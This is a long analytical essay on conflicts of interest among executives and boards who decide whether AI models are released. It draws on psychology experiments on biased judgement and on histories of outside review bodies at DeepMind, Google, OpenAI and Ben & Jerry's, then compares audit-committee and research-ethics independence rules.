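Someone reviewing an AI model, like an auditor, is supposed to be impartial. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms five cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half the auditors imagined that the company had hired them, and the others imagined that they worked for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor.

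The difference is modest, but the auditors had reason to be careful. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a criminal conviction, and the title of their consent form mentioned bias. Nobody asked them to justify their answers to a client, and no real client would pay them. Their age and experience did not affect the result.

In a second experiment, Moore and colleagues recruited 112 people, mostly in their twenties, to play the buyer and seller of a company and the agents who advised them. After reporting to their clients, the agents gave the experimenters a private valuation. The experimenters asked them to be as impartial as possible and paid them extra if they came close to the $14 million that a panel of professors had estimated. The sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

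The agents knew that their role had affected their valuations, but not by how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but those valuations averaged $4.2 million below the professors' figure. In a third experiment, 57% of agents bet that their private valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts', and only 25% were right. A reviewer's confidence in a verdict may therefore be weak evidence that the verdict is sound.

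The second experiment also varied the agents' pay. Some received a flat fee, some shared in their client's result, and others hoped for future business from the client. The type of pay made no significant difference to their private valuations, though with only 56 agents, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. But the agents on a flat fee gained nothing from a biased valuation and still produced one. If the same is true of AI companies, a finance chief who sells all their shares would still be prone to bias from working for the chief executive.

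Professionals often fail to notice when conflicts of interest have compromised them. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call this "moral seduction" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*. Penalties for dishonesty do little to prevent it, because people who believe their own judgement don't think they have done anything to be punished for.

### Defending an earlier decision

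Executives on a release committee may be in Ronald Castille's position in the *Williams* case, ruling on something they once approved. The psychologist Barry Staw tested the effect of such a commitment in a 1976 experiment, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*. He asked 240 business students to play an executive allocating a company's research money. Some chose which of two divisions should receive the first round of funding, while others were told that a predecessor had chosen. All of them then saw how the chosen division had performed and decided how much of another $20 million to give it.

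Students who had picked a division themselves gave it about $13 million after it did badly, while students who had inherited the choice gave it about $9 million. The gap was much smaller when the division had done well. The students seem to have been trying to rescue a decision that looked like a mistake, since a simple preference for the division they had picked would have shown up in both cases.

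An executive who sees a worrying test result late in a project is in a similar position, because another round of safety training and a launch might still show that the earlier approval was right. Moore and colleagues offer a related explanation for their results. People who have argued for a position feel inconsistent if they privately doubt it, and the easiest way to resolve this is to start believing it. An executive who has promised investors a new model by the summer has the same motive to believe it will be ready.

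Staw's students were playing a role and had no career to protect. They also made the second decision soon after the first, so the experiment cannot show whether commitment weakens or strengthens over a year. It does suggest an easy precaution, giving the final decision to someone who did not approve the project at the start.

### How much room the evidence leaves

Moore and colleagues chose cases that the accounting rules did not settle, because a clear rule leaves less to an auditor's judgement. More information doesn't necessarily help. In a bargaining experiment reported in Thompson and Loewenstein's *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (1992), negotiators who received more background information, and so had more facts to choose from, made more self-serving judgements.

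The evidence on a new AI model leaves a lot of room for interpretation. If a model fails to help testers design a weapon, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right way to ask. A model that behaves well in a test may not continue to do so after release. Even if the company could measure perfectly what a model can do, it would not know how many people will try to misuse the model, or how much harm they would do with other tools anyway. A reviewer who wants to release the model can take the more reassuring view of each question without ignoring any results.

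Some decisions leave less room for bias. If a model gives anyone who asks a working plan for a biological weapon, even a very biased reviewer will struggle to call the model safe. If models should be rejected when their risk is above 1%, a reviewer who estimates every risk at half its true value will wrongly approve only those with a true risk between 1% and 2%. Above 2%, even the halved estimate is over the threshold. The premise about uncertain evidence therefore holds mainly for borderline models.

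A safety framework can further limit discretion by specifying in advance which test results require which protections. But someone still has to decide whether an ambiguous result requires protections, and management can rewrite the framework.

### Who corrects the reviewer

Companies differ most in whether anyone corrects a biased reviewer. A colleague, director, outside evaluator or regulator might catch the mistake, depending on their own position. In the valuation experiment, agents could endorse their client's figure or suggest a change. Among agents who shared in the client's result and suggested a change, 70% recommended a more extreme figure and 10% a more moderate one. Even among agents on a flat fee, the split was 56% to 22%. These percentages come from small groups, but they show how a second reviewer who works for the first can make an error worse.

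The easiest correction is for the company to disclose who has a stake, so that everyone else can make allowances for it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with 147 students and six jars of coins. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for guessing its value accurately. Advisers examined the jar closely and suggested a value to the estimators. In one group, advisers earned more if the estimator was accurate. In the other groups, they earned more if the estimator guessed too high, and the researchers told only some of the estimators about this incentive.

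The jars held $18.16 on average. Cain's doctoral dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the results:

| Average per jar | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
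| Adviser's pay | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure led the advisers to exaggerate more. The estimators trusted the advice a little less, but not enough to offset the added exaggeration, so they made larger errors than estimators who did not know about the conflict. The changes in pay were only borderline statistically significant.

Disclosure may have this effect for two reasons. Advisers who expect others to discount their advice may exaggerate it to compensate (strategic exaggeration). They may also feel free to give biased advice because they have warned the listener (moral licensing). *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports strong evidence for moral licensing from a later study, in which people judged misleading advice to be less unethical if a disclosure came first. The evidence for strategic exaggeration was mixed, because some advisers became more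 restrained.

The coin experiment was flawed because people tended to underestimate how much the jars held, so ignoring inflated advice could make them less accurate. Cain's dissertation describes a second experiment that avoided this problem, using 261 people and the sale prices of four Pittsburgh houses. Advisers with no conflict suggested about $204,500 on average, those with a hidden conflict $236,137, and those who had to disclose it $255,394. Estimators who were warned of the conflict discounted the advice significantly but still earned less than those who received no warning.

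Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between two dice, one with clearly better prizes. Some advisers would win a prize only if the chooser picked the worse die. When these advisers recommended it, 52% of choosers followed the advice if the adviser's interest was hidden and 81% if it was disclosed, although disclosure made them trust the advice less. Refusing the advice would have looked like an accusation, and choosers felt pressure to help the adviser. A director may feel similar pressure when a chief executive declares a large shareholding and then asks the board to approve a launch.

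This pressure was weaker when the disclosure came privately from someone other than the adviser, when the people choosing made their decision away from the adviser, and when they had time to think. A board could create all of these conditions. The company secretary could send directors a list of interests before the meeting, and the directors could vote later without the chief executive in the room.

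Other studies have found conditions in which disclosure works better. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, it may help if people can punish biased advisers or get many rounds of feedback. A second opinion can also help, but only when the listener hears both opinions at once, knows which adviser has the conflict, and can see that the conflicted advice is clearly biased. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used coin jars to study advisers who had to worry about their reputations, and suggested that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

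Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, accept that experiments on disclosure have had mixed results, but doubt that the encouraging ones apply to real life. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Bias in an AI company's safety report is much harder to assess. Readers know that the company wants to sell the model, but few can work out how far that has affected a particular judgement in the report, and it may be years before events show whether the judgement was right. Disclosure is still worth requiring, because people who don't know about a conflict cannot ask for stronger safeguards.

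### From the laboratory to an AI company

Most of the people in these experiments were students or other volunteers playing for small sums, who might have been more careful with more at stake. Some evidence comes from people with more experience or more to lose. The auditors in Moore and colleagues' experiment were professionals, and Stark and Milyavsky, who studied 468 law students, note that earlier research found self-serving judgements among lawyers. Babcock and Loewenstein found the bias in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. In the Indian state of Gujarat, pollution auditors reported more accurately after researchers changed how they were hired and paid.

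Unlike a laboratory volunteer, a release committee at an AI company can spend weeks on a decision and hear from specialists who disagree. Its members may also know enough about the model to outweigh some bias. When Babcock and colleagues asked students to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating, the gap between the two sides' predictions fell from $21,783 to $4,676, and only one of 23 pairs failed to settle. A company could likewise make reviewers write down the best reasons against a release before they vote. The exercise might work less well on founders, because they have spent years on their side of the case and the students had only just been assigned theirs.

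Some founders sincerely fear AI, and this affects how they weigh its possible harms. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the founder too, so for that kind of harm the founder's *k* may be well above 0.1. Fear could also make a founder take warning signs more seriously. But many possible harms, such as a cyberattack on a hospital, would fall almost entirely on other people. A founder can also fear AI in general while being too confident about their own model. In earlier research, Babcock and colleagues told participants about self-serving bias, but this did not reduce it. The participants expected the bias in their opponents but seemed to think they were immune.

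A founder who is frightened of AI but believes the world is safer with their own company ahead may treat the danger as a reason to release a model. Holding the model back prevents less harm if a rival is about to release an equally dangerous one. But the founder can only estimate how soon the rival will launch and how dangerous its model will be, and has a stake in both estimates.

The prospect of a ruined reputation gives reviewers a reason to be more cautious. In the earlier example, a purely self-interested reviewer stood to gain 1 from the release and might lose 10. To lower that reviewer's threshold from 10% to the public's 1%, the possible loss would have to be 100, so a disaster would have to do another 90 in damage to the reviewer's reputation. If people would trace the harm to the model only one time in three, that damage would have to be 270 when they did. Reputation is therefore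 a better safeguard against a spectacular failure with an obvious cause than against a slow rise in fraud to which many companies' models contribute.

The effect of reputation on a reviewer also depends on whose opinion they care about. People's judgements tend to drift towards the known wishes of whoever they answer to, according to research cited by Moore and colleagues. A reviewer who answers mainly to a chief executive eager to launch may care more about being seen as helpful than about being right. An article in Scientific American argues that accountability is more likely to reduce bias when outsiders can observe the results and expect care and accuracy. Unpublished release decisions don't meet that condition, because outsiders can't see them.

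None of these experiments involved people deciding whether to release an AI model. They give good reason to expect that a stake will push founders and executives towards approval, but they don't show how often it would change the decision. The eight-percentage-point difference among auditors, for example, is not an estimate for AI companies. Founders' bias could be stronger because they have larger stakes and much longer attachments than the people in the experiments, or weaker because of careful procedures and dissenting colleagues. The finding most likely to carry over is that wanting to be impartial is not enough to prevent bias. The agents in the valuation experiment tried to be fair and earned money for accuracy, but they were still millions of dollars off.

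## The case for insiders and the record of outside boards

Evidence that a stake biases people does not settle who should review a model, because a reviewer with no stake may understand the model poorly, hear about it too late, or have no way to make anyone act on the verdict. Companies have also tried outside boards, several of which ended badly.

### What insiders bring

People who train a model know which tests it passed easily, which took several attempts, and which ones nobody got round to running. An outsider has to learn this from them. In January 2016 Hassabis said that the main purpose of DeepMind's Ethics Board was, for the time being, to educate its own members, according to The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* In July 2017, after a year of special access to staff and systems, a separate panel of outside reviewers for DeepMind's medical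 division still did not seem entirely sure how the company used AI on health data, Quartz reported.

Insiders also see problems earlier. A research director can question a project in its second week, while a board that meets four times a year may first hear of it when the launch date is set. Insiders can carry out their own decisions, too. A chief executive who decides to delay a model can move staff and explain the delay to customers and investors, while an outside board would need the chief executive to do those things.

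The boldest claim for insiders is that founders may care more about safety than their shareholders do. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, told The Guardian that, as far as he knew, Google's 2014 offer was not the best financially. He thought DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised a neutral ethics and safety board.

Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA gives a more recent example in a 2026 paper whose abstract appears on LexBlog. That February, Anthropic resisted demands from the US Department of Defense at great commercial risk, while OpenAI did not visibly resist, although it had more elaborate rules to protect its mission. Goldblatt concludes that the leaders' conviction, not corporate form, explains the difference. The example covers only one episode and two companies, and OpenAI could have resisted in private without outsiders knowing.

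These arguments support different roles for insiders. Expertise is a reason to have the model's developers present evidence and answer questions, which they can do without a vote. Early knowledge is a reason to have insiders review projects early, and their power to carry out a decision is a reason to consult them before making it. Only the claim that founders care deeply about safety is a reason to let them make the final decision. Tallinn's story counts against that claim, because the founders who cared so much also wanted a neutral board.

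### A seat at the table

After the long negotiations with Google failed, Hassabis came to believe that taking part in decisions and earning trust achieve more than formal structures. Suleyman, who had pushed hardest for an outside board, came to a similar conclusion. Their opinion deserves some weight because they spent years pursuing a formal structure. But Google never gave them the board they wanted, so they learned how hard it is to get a powerful parent company to accept such a structure, and little about how it would have worked.

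A founder who works inside the company has real influence. The founder hears of plans early and can object in private, and the company has a reason to listen because losing the founder would hurt it. All of this depends on one person staying in the right job, winning the important arguments and keeping the same views.

On 5 August 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of Gemini, and reports to Pichai. Hassabis told staff that AGI was close and that getting the next steps right was critical for humanity.

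Hassabis may have gained influence over the long-term questions, since his new role centres on AGI strategy and science and he no longer runs a laboratory. But Kavukcuoglu now has day-to-day control of the models, and it is not publicly known whether Hassabis can still stop a release. Kavukcuoglu may be just as careful, but people who relied on their trust in Hassabis now have to decide whether to trust him too.

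Another departure that day suggests that even a senior position inside a company has limits. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left after 27 years to co-found Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that aims to automate research. Dean told the *New York Times* that working outside a public company left room for decisions not purely in the company's financial interest. His departure was not a complete break, since Alphabet is a founding investor in the new company.

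A trusted insider can also lose the argument, as DeepMind's founders did in 2021, or change their mind. Outsiders will have trouble telling whether the change is sincere and well founded or the result of a rival's launch.

### DeepMind Health's panel, 2016 to 2018

Outsiders also have incentives, which could make them too strict or too lenient. Those who would share the blame for a disaster but not the gains from a launch may be too cautious. Finding fault can also help their reputations, because it is an easy way to look independent. But if the company picks and reappoints them, the easiest way to keep the job is to be agreeable.

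DeepMind Health, the laboratory's medical division, announced a panel of independent reviewers when it launched in February 2016. The nine members included Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, who chaired it, and Richard Horton, the editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*. In its first annual report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) said it knew of no other company that had set up a similar body. Members signed no non-disclosure agreements and could talk freely to the press. DeepMind gave the panel £50,000 a year, and the panel could hire any expert without asking permission. Its only duty was to publish an annual report.

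Suleyman wrote in that report that he had wanted people who could be angry and critical, and would "yell at us". He had not known any of them before, and admitted that DeepMind's lawyers had needed some convincing about the lack of non-disclosure agreements. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, Hetan Shah, the director of the Royal Statistical Society, urged other companies to copy the arrangement. But the panel could look, advise and publish without having the power to stop anything.

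Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, reacted badly to the panel's criticism. Critics of such panels say their members attack the company for show, and this panel's reports are a fair test of that claim.

The most serious matter before the reviewers in 2017 was a deal in which the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, gave DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients, which DeepMind used to test Streams, an app that alerts doctors and nurses to signs of kidney injury. Britain's privacy regulator found that the trust had broken data protection law. The reviewers were milder, agreeing that the original agreement lacked clarity but seeing no evidence that DeepMind had breached its contracts or data-sharing agreements, according to ITPro's *Review agrees that DeepMind-NHS deal "lacked clarity"*. Reviewers who wanted to look tough could easily have sided with the regulator against DeepMind.

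In its second report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) praised the company's work with patients as the area that had changed most, and judged that DeepMind was setting a high standard in making Streams easy to use correctly. Some of its criticisms were small and practical, such as that DeepMind paid its patient advisers in shop vouchers instead of cash, which the panel thought was hardest on the poorest. The panel did not believe DeepMind had a hidden profit motive, but warned that the public would suspect one unless the company explained how it meant to make money.

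The panel also asked whether DeepMind's promises would survive a new chief executive or an instruction from Alphabet. DeepMind had promised to keep patient data apart from Google, but its breast-screening project was going to use Google's cloud. The reviewers accepted that the cloud was secure but wanted DeepMind to say plainly what the promise meant. They also recommended finding ways to make its public commitments last even where the law did not require them.

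The reviewers do not seem to have criticised DeepMind for show. A sceptic might instead suspect them of being too gentle, because the company controlled who joined the panel and whether it had any money. Suleyman, as DeepMind's head of applied AI, had final approval over new members. The reviewers had started out unpaid to show their independence, but found that unsustainable as the work grew and proposed a fee of £6,157 a year. But a captured panel would probably not have asked in public whether Alphabet could break DeepMind's promises.

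DeepMind welcomed the report. King (2018) wrote in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* that the reviewers' "robust challenges make us better". In an interview that month, Huppert said Suleyman had offered assurances about independence from Alphabet and Google (BloombergQuint, *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says*, 2018).

Five months later, on 13 November 2018, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that the Streams team would join Google, and called the move a major milestone. According to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*, DeepMind then scrapped the panel, saying it focused too much on Britain and was "unlikely to be the right structure" for an international business. Medical Device Network reported that Google announced no plans to set up a similar panel or to keep publishing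 contracts with the health service, as DeepMind had done.

DeepMind had a point that a British panel built around London hospitals would have struggled to oversee a global business. But that was a reason to recruit new members, and it hardly explains having no panel at all. The episode also counts against relying on a trusted founder, because Suleyman had created the panel and vouched for DeepMind's independence, yet his name was on the announcement that ended both the panel and that independence.

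### Google's outside council, 2019

Google's next outside advisory board lasted nine days. On 26 March 2019 Kent Walker, its chief legal officer, announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to consider hard cases under the company's AI Principles. The eight members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti and the former diplomat William Burns. They were to meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a report on their discussions afterwards. Walker said that the council could not veto projects but that its reports would "help keep us honest", according to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an “AI council” to head off controversy* (2019).

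Critics objected at once to two members. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and critics accused her of working against the rights of gay and transgender people. Dyan Gibbens ran a drone company, and Google had written its AI Principles in response to a staff revolt over Google's own work on military drone footage. On 4 April Google added a note to its original announcement, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), saying that the council could not function as intended "in the current environment" and that the company was starting over.

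Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist on the council, thought something valuable had been lost. She wrote in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* that the members were going to spend their whole first meeting testing a facial recognition policy that Google had drafted internally. The people she spoke to at Google seemed deeply disturbed by what the technology could do. Google told her it had picked people who knew things the company did not, would say exactly what they thought, and could still listen and change their minds. It wanted a broad range of views but did not intend anyone to represent a particular group.

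Those criteria are sensible for a private seminar, but Google had announced the names from a conference stage as evidence that it took ethics seriously, and the public judged each appointment as an endorsement. Bryson's account suggests that the members could have improved the facial recognition policy. The critics could answer that eight people with no veto, working perhaps four days a year, would mostly have helped Google's reputation. The council never met, so nobody can settle the disagreement.

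The affair does show how little protection an advisory body has. Google was not obliged to keep the members for a fixed term, so it could dismiss all eight to end a dispute over two of them.

### The OpenAI board, November 2023

OpenAI's directors had far more power than either of these groups. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it moved its operations into a for-profit subsidiary so that Microsoft could invest, but the nonprofit's directors kept full control and chose their own successors. Their job was to ensure that OpenAI built safe AGI that benefited all of humanity. The company told investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

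Only three of the board's six members were outsiders. The insiders were Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, a co-founder who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The outsiders were Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a management scientist at the RAND Corporation; and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive. The outsiders were one vote short of a majority, so they needed an insider's vote to remove Altman, and Sutskever joined them.

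The legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) reconstruct what followed, mostly from press reports, in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*. On 17 November 2023 the directors dismissed Altman on a video call. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Reporters pointed to worries that Altman was commercialising products too fast, and to a quarrel over a paper in which Toner had criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised its rival Anthropic. The board reportedly learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened.

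Microsoft, which owned 49% of the subsidiary, had a few minutes' warning of Altman's removal. It pressed for his return and then offered jobs to him, Brockman and their colleagues. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One of them replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission.

On 20 November about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Sutskever signed their letter, and so did Mira Murati, whom the board had named interim chief executive three days earlier. On 22 November the board gave in and Altman returned as chief executive. D'Angelo was the only director to stay on, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

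People have drawn different lessons from those five days. One is that outsiders should not try to run a company they do not understand. The directors seem to have badly misjudged how the staff would react, and a decision has little effect if nobody will carry it out. This is the strongest evidence for the insiders' argument about carrying out decisions. But Sutskever worked with those employees every day and misjudged them too.

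Others think the board lacked information. If the reports about ChatGPT are right, the directors could not count on being told about even the company's most important launch. A board that uninformed has trouble reviewing individual decisions and may conclude that its only real choice is whether to keep the chief executive.

The employees' letter is also weaker evidence for Altman than it looks, because many of the employees held equity, which gave them much the same conflict of interest as a founder. They knew him better than most people did and may have been right about him, but they were not neutral. Toner and McCauley drew a different lesson from the affair, arguing in *The Economist* in May 2024 that AI companies must not govern themselves.

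### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter compare OpenAI's directors to the board of Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker. They call both groups "self-appointed mission guardians", meaning people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. Fried and Reiter argue that such guardians may do too much, harming both investors and their own mission, because nobody can replace them and nothing rewards them for succeeding. They also agree with the usual complaint that guardians can do too little, because founders, investors and staff with shares wear them down.

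When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave the brand's social mission to an eleven-seat board. Unilever appointed two directors, and the other nine elected one another. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive. The two sides had frequent disputes but kept them private for about twenty years. According to the board, it objected in 2008 to closing a Vermont factory, and Unilever agreed to keep the factory open.

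In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's board decided, against Unilever's wishes, not to renew the licence of the company that made and sold its ice cream in Israel and in Israeli settlements in the occupied territories. At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Unilever soon lost almost $10 billion in market value, though it had also published disappointing results at about that time. In June 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to the business there, which allowed the settlement sales that the directors had wanted to stop to continue indefinitely.

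Unilever spun off its ice-cream brands in 2025. The new owner imposed term limits that removed the board's chair and two other directors, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign its code of conduct. The former directors are challenging the changes in court.

Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's board failed in a similar way. The board nearly wiped out the investors, Altman stayed, and several of the researchers most concerned about safety eventually left to start competing companies. The paper came out in May 2026, just before Anthropic filed confidentially to go public (Fortune, 2026). Fried and Reiter single out Anthropic's arrangement as less risky for investors because a large enough majority of stockholders can dismiss its guardians, but they acknowledge that this also makes the guardians less able to protect the public.

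Other companies have operated peacefully under self-appointed controllers. A charitable trust controls the Hershey chocolate company, and a foundation controls the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk. But Fried and Reiter point out that both bodies need the company's profits to fund their charitable work, so their interests largely match those of investors. A board that may have to give up profits for safety has a harder job than either of them.

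The authors acknowledge that two cases are not many. They also concede that guardians might work well for decades and that OpenAI's directors may have had motives other than safety. They say they do not know whether society is better off with such guardians at OpenAI. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

The losses to investors prove little to anyone whose main concern is the public. Fried and Reiter accept this, since guardians who cost investors money while advancing the mission would be doing their job. Their case rests on the claim that the guardians harmed the mission they were meant to protect. This is fairly clear at Ben & Jerry's, but it is a guess at OpenAI, because the researchers who left might have gone anyway, and nobody knows how safe the company would have been if the board had never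 acted.

The best reply to the paper is that both boards failed because they attempted something drastic that they lacked the power to finish. Ben & Jerry's directors could refuse a licence, but they could not stop Unilever from handing over the business. When OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, they could not keep the staff. The dispute over the Vermont factory was much narrower, and the board apparently got its way without a public fight. A review body that can hold back one model until the company fixes a fault is closer to the factory case. If it holds back a model wrongly, the company loses some months of revenue and the public waits for a useful product, which can do serious harm but rarely destroys the company.

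Fried and Reiter also object that if only one or two AI companies have guardians, their rivals will rush to take up whatever the guardians turn down. The reply above does not answer this objection, and such competition does limit what any company's reviewers can achieve. But it limits a cautious founder who takes part in the decisions just as much, so it is no reason to prefer insiders.

### Which failures came from independence

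In each case, if a group of employees with the same powers would also have failed, the outsiders' independence was not the problem.

A committee of DeepMind employees would have been no safer than the Health panel when the division moved to Google, because the company could have abolished either one and neither could have blocked the move. The panel lacked power and any guarantee that it would continue to exist, as its members had more or less pointed out five months earlier.

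Google's 2019 outside council is a more mixed case. A council of executives would have survived, mainly because Google did not publish the names of its internal reviewers, so nobody could have protested about them. Publicity makes outside reviewers more credible, but it also exposes every appointment to attack. Google seems to have chosen the members without checking whether its critics would accept them, then dissolved the council as soon as they objected. Better selection might have prevented the dispute, and guaranteed terms would have let the council survive it.

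The directors' independence probably did contribute to what happened at OpenAI. Because they had no shares and little daily contact with the staff, they could consider the end of the company more calmly than its employees could. That was partly their purpose, since a board that would never put the company at risk cannot credibly threaten to. Their greater weakness was that, although they had complete legal control, the company could not function without its staff or Microsoft's money.

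Ben & Jerry's comes closest to a case of a board failing because it was independent. The directors took up a cause that, in Fried and Reiter's view, fell outside the company's historical mission, and for more than four years nobody removed them. Employees would have answered to a chief executive whom Unilever had appointed, and would almost certainly have backed down. Independent directors need to answer to someone who has no stake in the profits and can tell when they have strayed from the mission. Simply letting the owner dismiss them would leave them unable to resist the owner when it mattered.

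## What makes a review body independent

The directors of Ben & Jerry's chose most of their own colleagues, which kept Unilever from packing the board, but Unilever could still hand over the business they were arguing about. A review body can be free in one respect and helpless in another. Six questions cover most of what went wrong with the boards and panels described so far:

1. Who appoints the members, and who can remove them?
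2. What do they earn from the company, or own of it?
3. What may they see?
4. Do their decisions bind the company?
5. Who sets the standard they apply?
6. May they publish what they find?

A single weakness can undermine a review body that is otherwise independent. DeepMind Health's reviewers could speak freely, but DeepMind could scrap the panel. OpenAI's directors had full legal control but reportedly learned of ChatGPT too late to use that control. Google's reviewers kept their powers when management rewrote the AI Principles, but the new version gave them fewer grounds for saying no.

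Pay erodes independence more gradually, by making reviewers reluctant to disagree with the company when they are due for reappointment. When a review body works in secret, outsiders cannot see its other failures, which is why they still cannot tell how well Google's ATRC worked.

A strength in one area can partly make up for a weakness in another. Schuett and colleagues point out that a board without legal force can still publish its objections, and that its members can threaten to resign. In June 2022, nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, publicly resigned after the company announced, without consulting them, that it planned to put Tasers on drones in schools. But members can resign only once, and the resignations effectively ended the board.

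### The audit committee rule

American law already defines independence in detail for one kind of reviewer, the audit committee, which is the group of directors that oversees a company's accounts and its outside auditor. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, set requirements for these committees. The Securities and Exchange Commission's 2003 rule, *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees*, bars stock exchanges from listing companies that do not meet these requirements.

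*Listing standards relating to audit committees*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows only directors on the committee and sets two tests of independence. First, members may not accept any "consulting, advisory, or other compensatory fee" from the company, apart from their pay for serving on the board and its committees. A chief executive fails this test because a salary counts as a compensatory fee. A fee paid to a member's spouse, or to a law firm or bank in which the member is a partner, counts as a fee to the member. Second, members may not be affiliated persons, meaning people who control the company, are controlled by it, or are under common control with it.

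The rule also gives the committee the power to hire, pay and oversee the outside auditor, who reports to it directly, and to settle disagreements between the auditor and management. The committee can hire its own lawyers and advisers, and the company has to pay whatever the committee decides is appropriate. Employees must have a confidential, anonymous way to send the committee their concerns about the accounts. A safety committee with the same powers would not have to rely on the chief executive's account of a new model.

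The rule is much looser about shares than about fees. It treats people as not controlling a company if they are not executive officers and own no more than 10% of any class of its voting shares. In a company worth $500 billion with a single class of shares, a director could own $50 billion of stock and stay within that limit. This makes some sense for accounting, since false accounts hurt shareholders and a large shareholder wants to catch them. But a director with that much stock has the same conflict of interest as a founder over a model that is profitable but dangerous.

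The rule also doesn't cover who elects the directors. Founders who hold most of the votes, as Page and Brin do at Alphabet, can choose every member of the board from which the committee is drawn. A newly listed company needs only one independent committee member at first, a majority after 90 days and a fully independent committee after a year.

The rule's biggest gap is its subject matter. It covers accounting and auditing at listed companies, so it gives an engineer worried about a model's ability to design pathogens no right to reach the committee. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that an accord six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 calls for an independent board committee on AI safety controls, but the accord is voluntary.

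### The research ethics rule

Universities and hospitals in the United States have institutional review boards (IRBs), which approve research on human subjects. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), no member may take part in the first or any later review of a project in which they have a "conflicting interest", "except to provide information requested by the IRB". This rule concerns a member's interest in a particular project, while the audit committee rule covers a person's general ties to the company.

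Florida State University's *Conflicting Interests of IRB Members* requires a member of an institutional review board who has a conflict to tell the chair, stay in the room only to answer questions about the research, and leave for the discussion and the vote. If the board had assigned that member to review the project, it gives the review to someone else. The board can therefore use the member's knowledge without giving them a say in the decision. An AI company reviewing a model could apply the same rules to the head of the team that trained it.

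The rule requires very little independence of the board as a whole, since only one member must have no other tie to the institution. The board's membership list must record whether each member is, for example, an employee or a stockholder, so the rule plainly allows for such members. A board with one outsider and a dozen employees can approve a project that will bring the institution a large grant, as long as no member has a conflicting interest in that project.

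The meaning of "conflicting interest" is also open to argument. OHRP, the federal office that oversees research ethics boards, had to interpret the phrase for a National Cancer Institute board that reviewed children's cancer trials and included investigators from the network that ran them. After deliberating, the office chose a narrower reading and accepted the institute's criteria with changes. Experts in a small field often work with the people they review, so a strict reading could have left the board short of specialists.

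Recusal would work less well at an AI company than at a university. A university runs hundreds of unrelated studies, so a review board member who withdraws from one can still vote on the rest. If an AI company earns most of its money from one family of models, nearly everyone who works there has an interest in the next release. Requiring all of them to withdraw would leave an internal committee with almost no members. If only the people who built the model had to withdraw, most of the remaining members would still have an interest in its release.

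The two rules would work better together. The first would keep people on the company's payroll off the committee, and the second would remove members who have a stake in a particular project. Neither rule requires members to publish their reasons or gives them a standard for deciding when a model is too dangerous.

### Inside access and outside freedom

Schuett and colleagues divide the design of an AI ethics board into five choices: its responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making and resources. Legal structure involves the hardest trade-off. Members of an internal board are employees, so they know whom to ask and how the company works, but management can disband the board at will and retaliate against members who object.

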